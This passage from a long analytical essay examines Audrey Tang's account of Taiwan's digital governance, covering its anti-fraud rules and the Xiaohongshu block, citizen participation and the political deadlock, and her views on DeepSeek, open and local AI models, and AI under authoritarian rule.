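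The journalist suggested that Europeans might call this too much regulation. Tang replied that "we don't even look at the content" and that it was only joint liability. She has a point, because officials don't decide which opinions may circulate, and companies are penalized for refusing to accept responsibility. But someone has to decide that an advertisement was a scam before a platform owes anybody money. Platforms will also remove whatever looks risky to avoid paying, as Meta's 10.9 million removals suggest. The system therefore does rely on takedowns, which companies carry out against paid fraud. Removing paid fraud is much easier to defend than removing political posts, but slowing down a whole platform also affects everything lawful on it.

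Taiwan also restricts TikTok. Government offices may not use software, services or hardware that a foreign adversary effectively controls. Tang said that the first official document she signed at the new digital ministry in 2022 extended this ban to public venues like train stations. While minister, she linked the ban in *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, when hackers put hostile messages on station signboards. Taiwan also bans TikTok on school networks, but adults can use it on their own phones and connections. "We do not ban TikTok outright," Tang told Truex in August 2025, calling Taiwan rare in this respect.

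That remains true of TikTok, and many democracies keep it off government devices. But four months later, Taiwan blocked a different Chinese app for everyone.

### The block on Xiaohongshu

Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, is a Chinese app similar to Instagram. More than three million people in Taiwan used it, many of them young, for advice on make-up, travel and shopping. In October 2025 the government wrote to the app's parent company through the body that handles contacts with China, demanding improvements within 20 days. The government received no answer, according to a Taiwanese news agency report quoted on Cofacts. On 4 December the interior ministry ordered internet providers to block the app for a year. The providers did this through the domain name system, the internet's address book, the Taipei Times reported. Their servers do not give phones the address for Xiaohongshu,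 but users can get round the block with another address server or a virtual private network.

Tang has said that Xiaohongshu "actually triggered this clause", meaning the one percent rule, which she described as "throttling, not censorship". That description fits badly, because the government ordered a year's block in one step, under an emergency clause (Article 42) of the anti-fraud act, rather than slowing the app day by day. Focus Taiwan's *Xiaohongshu must improve anti-fraud, cybersecurity measures* (2025) used the word "throttle", but reported that the app loaded so slowly it was effectively unusable.

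Opposition parties objected at once. Chen reports that Taipei's mayor, a member of the Kuomintang (KMT), said the ruling party was imitating the authoritarianism it claims to oppose. According to TVBS News, a KMT legislator suggested in parliament that the block could amount to censorship.

Yinn-ching Lu and Shao-Kai Yang make the legal case against the block in *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They accept that the order was not aimed at any particular opinion, but argue that even a neutral restriction must be proportionate and leave people adequate alternatives, because Taiwan's constitution also protects the right to receive information. Since China blocks Facebook and Instagram, Xiaohongshu is one of the few places where Taiwanese and mainland Chinese users can meet. Lu and Yang also doubt that a power to take "necessary measures" covers a year-long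 block of an entire platform.

Their most damaging point is that the digital ministry's reporting service had logged 1,706 fraud cases on Xiaohongshu in two years and 22,015 on Facebook in a single month. Facebook has about six times as many users in Taiwan, but by these figures it had roughly 300 times as many cases a month.

Ma Shih-yuan, the deputy interior minister, answered that Meta, Google, LINE and TikTok had all cooperated and Xiaohongshu had not. He told Focus Taiwan that Meta has representatives in Taiwan and removes illegal advertisements, whereas the government had no way to protect Xiaohongshu's users. Ma also called the measure milder than China's complete bans. The best evidence for this defence is that TikTok is still allowed, since a government that simply wanted Chinese apps gone would have started with TikTok. Losses on Xiaohongshu were also rising fast. By Chen's figures,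 NT$115 million of the NT$133 million total (about US$4 million) was lost in the first 11 months of 2025.

But officials also spoke of Chinese "cognitive warfare", the slow reshaping of how young people see democracy. Chen calls it an open secret that the anti-fraud law served this larger purpose. If so, content did matter, even if nobody judged individual posts. It was also unclear how the company could get the block lifted. Ma conceded that even if Xiaohongshu wanted to appoint a representative in Taiwan, it would need official approval and face legal hurdles. Late in the year, the government had still not published a clear threshold for lifting the block, according to SETN's *小紅書要解禁了？*.

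On 30 November 2026 the ministry extended the block indefinitely. New Vision's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that fraud reports involving the app fell by 77.2 percent and losses by 71.5 percent between the 11 months before the order and the 11 months after it. Blocking any app should reduce the number of people defrauded through it, and the figures don't show whether the scammers moved to other platforms. People lost over NT$35 million through Xiaohongshu while it was blocked, so evidently many kept using it. Some connected through VPN servers in China, which Chinese media mocked as a "digital homecoming".

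Beijing accused Taiwan's government of "political manipulation marked by double standards", according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities' crude ban on Xiaohongshu*. Beijing itself censors the internet through the Great Firewall. Tang makes a similar charge against Beijing, saying it bans TikTok at home while exporting a version that amplifies extremes. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, runs a separate app, Douyin, for users in China.

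The two countries still differ greatly in what they block and how. China blocks thousands of sites, many of them for political content. It publishes no list and usually gives no reasons, and there is no independent court to appeal to. Taiwan blocked one app through a public order that cited a specific article of law, and legislators, lawyers and users openly attacked the decision.

Court review is weaker than this suggests. Critics quoted by Chen noted that declaring an emergency let the government act without a judge's approval. The company could still sue, but by January 2026 it had not publicly opposed the block, and its users' standing to sue is less clear. The Constitutional Court should have the final say in disputes over constitutional rights, but the legislature shut it down after an adverse ruling, according to USALI's *Taiwan's Deeply Divided Government* (2026). The extension also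 removed the block's time limit, which had been one of the clearer differences from a Chinese ban. Taiwan remains far from China's system, but Tang's claim that Taiwan does without censorship now needs an exception for an app with three million users.

### How often participation changes policy

Tang justifies platform rules by saying they come from the public, which raises the question of how often public participation decides anything. Taiwan has two main channels for participation besides occasional assemblies. vTaiwan, which g0v volunteers started with the government after the Sunflower Movement, uses online discussion to look for agreement on new laws. On Join, the government's petition site, anyone who collects 5,000 signatures can force a ministry to respond. Tang told Thompson that petitions had led to more than 100 meetings between officials and citizens.

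By 2018, vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues, and its organisers said the government had acted on about 80 percent of them, though acting can mean much less than adopting what participants agreed. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped start vTaiwan, complained that year that the government didn't have to follow the discussions.

The same gap exists on Join, where ministries must answer petitioners within 60 days but don't have to agree with them. Tang sometimes blurs this, as when she told Truex that people whose petition "is realized in 60 days" are more likely to bring in their neighbours. Join has had real successes, including its first petition, which sped up health insurance coverage for an expensive cancer drug. Haddock and Tang discussed that petition in a 2025 conversation about public administration, along with the participation officers, civil servants in each ministry who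 handle public engagement. For about three years before the pandemic, these officers took up two cases a month and chose one of them by vote from citizens' petitions, so officials had a large say in which petitions got a full hearing.

Tang told Richard Haddock that public participation adds little when an issue is neither urgent nor unclear. She thought it works best when trust in the government has broken down, and said that a government with 70 percent approval has no need to transform its relationship with citizens. During the pandemic, the command centre set the targets and volunteers worked on carrying them out fairly. The participation officers spent more time explaining policy than deliberating about it. This account is more modest than the one she gives foreign audiences, and more believable. It suggests that digital participation helps a government in trouble and otherwise improves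 the details of policy, but seldom sets the direction.

### The recall votes and the deadlock

Taiwan had both an urgent dispute and a breakdown of trust in 2025. The 2024 elections had given the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) the presidency and left the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party in control of the legislature. On 26 July 2025, voters in 24 districts decided whether to remove their KMT legislators. Chuang (2026) notes in *Polarization or Resilience?* that the 24 seats made up 21 percent of the legislature and that this was the first recall campaign on such a scale. All 24 legislators kept their seats, as did seven more in a second round in August.

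Truex asked Tang about this between the two rounds. He mentioned a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Lev Nachman and Wei-Ting Yen had warned that Taiwan's democracy was in trouble, and asked how resilient it was. "Very," Tang said. She said voters had rejected four weeks of heightened polarisation, in which talk of impurity and treason had reminded her of McCarthyism. Truex replied that, seen from outside, a party's attempt to remove legislators en masse "wasn't a good sign". Tang said the campaigners had seen it as self-defence against a legislature trying to weaken the cabinet and deadlock the Constitutional Court. She thought the signs now pointed to de-escalation.

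RealClearWorld's *Taiwan's Democracy Is Not in Trouble* (2025) also argued that the alarm was overdone. It objected that Nachman and Yen had issued their warning only after the DPP's defeat, though it agreed that polarisation was "a real and growing challenge". Tang had told Truex that hostility between rival camps in Taiwan is among the lowest in comparable societies.

Voters did reject the recalls, as Tang said, but the result did not lead the parties to de-escalate or compromise. In May 2026 the opposition tried to impeach President Lai but fell short of the required two-thirds majority, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Perfect Constitutional Storm* (2026). By October, Templeman's *Taiwan's Deadlocked Democracy* (2026) was describing a paralysed Constitutional Court, vacant regulators, a budget half a year late and a premier who had refused to countersign legislation.

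Templeman blames institutions badly designed for divided government more than polarisation or Chinese influence. If he is right, Tang's tools were never likely to solve the problem, because an assembly can show that citizens agree but can't make a legislature confirm judges or a premier sign a law. The tools also did little to improve the public argument. vTaiwan held an online discussion early in the 2024 protests against the new legislature's attempts to expand its powers. Tang told Haddock that a year later radicals had "hijacked the conversation" and bridge-building had gone quiet in the weeks before the vote, when it was most needed.

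This is close to what Tang says Beijing wants people to expect. A commentator on TaiwanPlus' *Premier's Refusal To Countersign and Government Deadlock In Taiwan* said in August 2026 that obstruction by both sides was reinforcing the story that Taiwan's democracy is chaotic or dysfunctional. Chinese campaigns can spread that story more easily when it is partly true.

Steven Levitsky, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *How Democracies Die*, said that October in CommonWealth Magazine's *Taiwan's Biggest Democratic Risk Is "Constitutional Hardball"* (2026) that Taiwan's democracy now outperforms America's. That fits Tang's confidence better than it fits talk of collapse. But he warned that partisan fights over the rules could leave Taiwan's democracy dysfunctional. Both camps in Taiwan have used constitutional hardball, pushing their legal powers to the limit against political rivals,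 without any help from Beijing.

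## Artificial intelligence: DeepSeek, central control and community-run models

Tang extends the contrast to artificial intelligence by distinguishing assistive intelligence from authoritarian intelligence. Assistive intelligence helps people do things for themselves or with one another, while authoritarian intelligence is AI through which, in Tang's words, "people enslave other people". She says that "it all depends on the norm", so the same technology may serve citizens in one society and control them in another. As evidence that Taiwan's norm is assistive, she says the country treats broadband as a human right and gives schoolchildren access to the fast chips that run AI.

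In a March interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang compared assistive intelligence to a pair of glasses. She was happy for AI to take over chores in which a person merely moves something from one machine to another. She thought AI should at most help when people deal with each other, for instance by translating. She said such AI doesn't need to be large or smarter than humans. The software that ran the small groups in the 2024 assembly on deepfake advertisements fits this description.

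Tang has also applied the authoritarian label outside China, to social media feeds. People who followed the same accounts used to see the same posts, she said, until companies brought in software that chose posts for each user and rewarded anger. Most of those companies were American, and their users included citizens of free countries, so a democratic norm did not prevent this kind of authoritarian intelligence. Much of Tang's recent work concerns how large an AI model is, where it runs and who can inspect it, which makes sense only if the technology's design matters as well as the norm.

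### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and change it. DeepSeek said it had made the model for a fraction of what its rivals spent, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

Tang was less impressed by DeepSeek's R1 than investors were. According to the transcript on archive.tw, she told the BBC that month that American models already reasoned as well as R1 or better. DeepSeek had saved money by having its model practise on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so it needed fewer people to label data. She thought R1 stood out because anyone could obtain it and smaller versions ran on a laptop.

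A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests for phishing messages or propaganda, but people who run their own copy can remove the safeguards, and no outsider has a record of what they do with it. This worried Tang, who said that governments already had such abilities, so the main beneficiaries would be small-time scammers and propagandists. A fake celebrity in an advertisement could now talk to each victim without a human accomplice.

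When the BBC interviewed her again in February, she talked mainly about censorship. In the transcript on archive.tw, she distinguished three layers of it:

- DeepSeek's app and website sometimes began an answer and then replaced it.
- The downloaded model skipped its usual reasoning on certain political topics and went straight to the official line.
- Even when the model did reason, its answers could reflect the slant of the text it had learned from.

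Downloading the model removes the first layer of censorship, and Tang said others were already dealing with the rest. The American search company Perplexity offered a version without the evasions, and the Japanese company CyberAgent had trained the model further on Japanese text. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had started a project to reproduce R1 from scratch without the censorship.

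Taiwan's government made a similar distinction. It barred public agencies and state-funded schools from using DeepSeek's app and website because Beijing could control the company that held the data. Tang said a version retrained outside Beijing's control would not pose the same security risk.

*Using AI to Strengthen Democracy*, an article by Chen and Wang first published in October 2024, before R1 existed, reports Tang's optimism that open models small enough for a USB drive would get past authoritarian censorship. She expected those models to come from the free world, but by August 2025, she was making the argument about Chinese ones. In a conversation with Truex that month, published on archive.tw, she said that "simple narrative control is failing." One would expect Chinese developers to have purged the 1989 Tiananmen killings from their training data, she said, yet their models could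 still be brought to discuss the killings, and people in China were themselves making uncensored versions.

Tang's warning and her hope both arise because a model's maker cannot control what people do with it once they have the file, whether they want an honest account of 1989 or a script for a fraud. Tang acknowledged in February that people were debating whether open source advances rights or undermines them by making scams easier. She wanted developers to work together to build defences against misuse, but that would not give anyone control over copies already in circulation.

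The warning is somewhat at odds with her own account of Taiwan, where she reports that impersonation scams fell steeply in 2025, the year R1 came out. If that is even roughly right, holding platforms liable for advertisements reduced these scams far more than the spread of open models could increase them, though this doesn't apply to scams that don't depend on advertisements.

Truex was skeptical of this hope. He reminded Tang that scholars such as Guobin Yang had argued in the 2000s that the party could not withstand the internet. Truex said the party had then mastered it with censorship and paid commenters, and was now "leading the world in containing generative AI". Tang replied, "The battle is still very much on."

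So far the evidence supports Truex. Tang had said in February that most people would choose a free chatbot without ideological filters. That is true in Taipei or Tokyo, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini do not offer them in mainland China, where most people use domestic apps and so encounter the first layer of censorship.

The state also supervises those apps closely. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a national registry where large platforms have had to file details of any recommendation system that could sway public opinion since March 2022, and update them when the system changes. Rules for generative AI add identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. An uncensored model running on a laptop avoids this supervision, but people have to want one and know where to find it. Such models will probably give a determined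 minority a way around state controls, as VPNs do.

### Neither Silicon Valley nor Beijing

Tang contrasted Taiwan with China when she argued about surveillance or censorship. Her argument about AI also involves the American companies that build most of the leading models.

Tang made this argument for the AI Now Institute in February 2026, before a global AI summit in India whose organisers spoke of democratising AI by spreading access to computing power. She thought wider access was necessary but could make matters worse by itself. She said that a country with its own servers that runs models following "the values of Silicon Valley or of Beijing" has only installed terminals for a distant authority and helped that authority collect data.

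In a Taipei Times op-ed that month, Julian Chu, a scientist living in the United States, made a similar argument, calling for an alternative to both Chinese state control and American corporate control of personal data. He wanted a public blockchain to record who owns data, with the state making the rules but not holding the data.

Tang now avoids naming China in some interviews. When a German journalist asked her about this in June 2026, she answered, according to the transcript on archive.tw, that countering an autocracy on its own terms means "you're already thinking like an autocrat". She compared the contest between the leading powers to a race between two Towers of Babel and said that most people in Beijing and Washington would not want it either. Her language has changed a lot since 2019, when as a minister she spoke of China's "surveillance statism", but she still objects to concentrated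 power.

She also argues that central control works badly. She told AI Now that intelligence will soon be spread across millions of AI agents, too many for any ministry to monitor. Even a totalitarian state that could watch them all, she said, would have only one line of defence, and it would make society brittle by taking power away from people outside the centre. She wanted co-operatives, advocacy groups and other bodies outside government and business to audit AI systems and test them for weaknesses.

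This is a good argument against relying on a central overseer alone, but a weaker one for doing without one, since Taiwan's rules against fraudulent advertisements depend on a national law and a ministry that can act against foreign companies. Tang's own proposals also need such a body. She told AI Now that a country should be able to measure the harm a foreign model does to its ways of relating and keep the model out of its workplaces and schools until the harm stops. Somebody would have to decide what counts as harm. Beijing could describe its own treatment of foreign chatbots in much the same way, so the difference would lie in whether the evidence was public and whether anyone could challenge the decision.

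### TAIDE and local models

Tang proposes instead that each community adapt an open model to its own language and customs. In an early conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, she complained that ChatGPT pretended to be fluent in Taigi, Hakka and Taiwan's indigenous languages but got them "all wrong". Taiwan recognises 20 national languages. She said open models let start-ups fill such gaps without paying for a licence.

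Tang told the German journalist that the same written word, *wōxīn*, describes a warm, happy feeling in Taiwan and a frustrated one in Beijing. If a model has learned one usage, speakers of the other will gradually pick it up, wherever the servers are. For her, sovereignty over AI therefore means that people can steer a model towards their own usage.

Tang's local example is TAIDE, a government-backed Taiwanese language model, alongside Japan's Swallow and Singapore's SEA-LION. Developers make these models by training an open model further on local material. Tang says she uses a version of TAIDE built on Gemma, an open model from Google. Google can't take back the copy or see what people type into it, which is a real gain in independence. But Google chose the design and most of the training data, and it decides whether to release a successor. TAIDE is also a national project, and a national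 model may serve a Hakka village no better than a foreign one.

Tang wants schools and individuals to adapt models too. In a July 2026 talk in Tokyo, transcribed on archive.tw (2026), she said she had spent three years tuning a model on her own laptop to draft her emails, and that 16 gigabytes of memory was enough. A school, she suggested, could use an idle computer room. She called this kind of AI a *kami*, after the local spirits of Japanese tradition, and contrasted it with a single tower that attracts lightning.

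Tang told the German journalist that local models are more than enough for personal and community use, but her own *kami* uses Claude Code, Codex and other tools from large companies. A small model that passes difficult work to a large one protects the user from some of the large model's influence, including the flattery Tang dislikes, but the user still depends on the large model.

### Checking the most capable systems

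Tang told AI Now that people in Taiwan talk about present-day fraud instead of the risk of human extinction. By the autumn she was saying more about dangerous AI. In archive.tw's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), a record of her appearance on Japanese television, she said the main question was whether society's capacity to check AI for damage could keep pace with AI's abilities. People had well over a decade to adjust their laws and habits to social media, but AI tools change month by month. She wanted every check to be open, so that others could verify what an AI was doing.

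She did not want all AI development to slow down. AI, she said, is as broad a term as "means of transport", which covers bicycles and rockets. People can work out how to check a system that only folds proteins or only folds clothes. The hardest system to check is one that can do anything and is run by people who let it decide what to do. She thought development of translation and other tools known to be safe should speed up, and that computing power meant for the least understood systems should go to safe uses.

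At an AI exhibition in May, Tang had given an example of a narrow check (transcript on archive.tw, 2026). A small model compares what another AI is about to do with rules approved in advance, and identifies the rule that allows or forbids it. People still have to choose the rules that the model enforces. Tang noted that OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and that Anthropic had collected the hopes and fears of 81,000 people. She asked how a company would go back to those people and show them what their input had changed.

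Citizens' assemblies like the one in 2024 are her main way of choosing the rules. Frazier, who interviewed her about them in October, writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls give only a broad idea of what people think of different AI regulations. An assembly can better show what people would accept after hearing the arguments. But the 2024 assembly's proposals had force because Taiwan's legislature turned them into law, and it cannot bind a laboratory in California.

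Redirecting computing power is even harder to reconcile with her case against central control. Co-operatives and schools cannot stop a company from training a larger model. That would take governments, or an agreement among the few companies able to build one. Tang seems to accept this, since in Tokyo she welcomed an appeal, signed by the head of Anthropic and others, asking the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. Her preference for many small systems bears on how people might use AI safely, but much less on who would restrain those building the most powerful ones.

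### Does AI favour authoritarian rule?

The best evidence, from Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition, suggests that AI helps authoritarian governments achieve their aims, which makes Tang's forecast less reassuring. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

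The researchers first found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. They then used the weather to test whether it worked, since police bought it where they expected trouble and a simple comparison of places with and without it would be misleading. Some weather conditions make people more likely to protest, and the police don't control them. These conditions led to less unrest in places where the police had already built up more facial-recognition capacity. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that places with the police technology were calmer merely because they were richer or more modern.

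The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. These included products for commercial customers as well as the government. Such a contract also made a company three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which repression funds innovation, which then strengthens repression.

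They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. The software they count includes routine new products and major upgrades, few of which are breakthroughs, and their data end before the rise of chatbots. But the findings are evidence against Tang's view that central control makes a society brittle, at least over a few years. The findings do support her view that the prevailing norm matters, because companies that grow by serving the police go on to sell abroad.

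Anastasopoulos and Lian give the best reason to think the advantage may not last. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If officials set it low, they punish many harmless people and provoke a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but officials must still choose a threshold, which is especially hard when real threats are rare.

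Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are organising a protest, and a system identifies 90 of them while wrongly flagging one percent of everyone else. The police then have a list of about 10,000 names, more than 99 percent of them wrong. Citizens also adapt by wearing masks or using coded language, and local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the result is a cycle of tightening and abrupt loosening. Their example is the end of zero-COVID, after protesters had held up blank sheets of paper that gave censors no words to ban.

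Other factors complicate the example. Officials locked cities down as a matter of policy, regardless of any software's threshold, and the virus was spreading too fast to contain. A government that doesn't mind arresting harmless people can also tolerate a long list of suspects. The police systems in the earlier study presumably made many mistakes, yet unrest still fell. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run. Both works may be right if surveillance prevents many small protests but leaves a government badly informed about a large one.

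Democracies must choose the same kind of threshold when they use software to look for fraud or crime. But they have courts and newspapers that can report the mistakes, as the Taichung judge did with the 1922 messages. This supports a version of Tang's argument that depends more on institutions than on whether the AI is central or local.

In Tokyo, Tang said there were now more autocracies than democracies, which is a bad sign if the prevailing political norm decides what AI is for. She remained optimistic because she saw a "civic wave" in schools, co-operatives and companies that give their members a say. That would help people who already have some freedom to organise, but she gave no reason to think it would spread to governments that forbid such organising.

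Taiwan also doesn't build the systems that matter most to the forecast. Its factories make many of the chips, but as of December 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Taiwan has shown how a democracy might regulate advertisements and adapt other people's models, but it has had no chance to show how one would govern a company at the frontier. Communities that want the most capable model they can download and change must often start with one from China, even though Tang's contrast places China on the closed side.

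Beijing is also preparing more AI legislation and safety standards, which could address the weak safeguards that Tang complained of in DeepSeek. But China's existing rules combine protection against misuse with political censorship, and the new ones may do the same. If they also discouraged companies from releasing open weights, scammers, Chinese dissidents and the communities Tang wants to help would all lose a source of new models.
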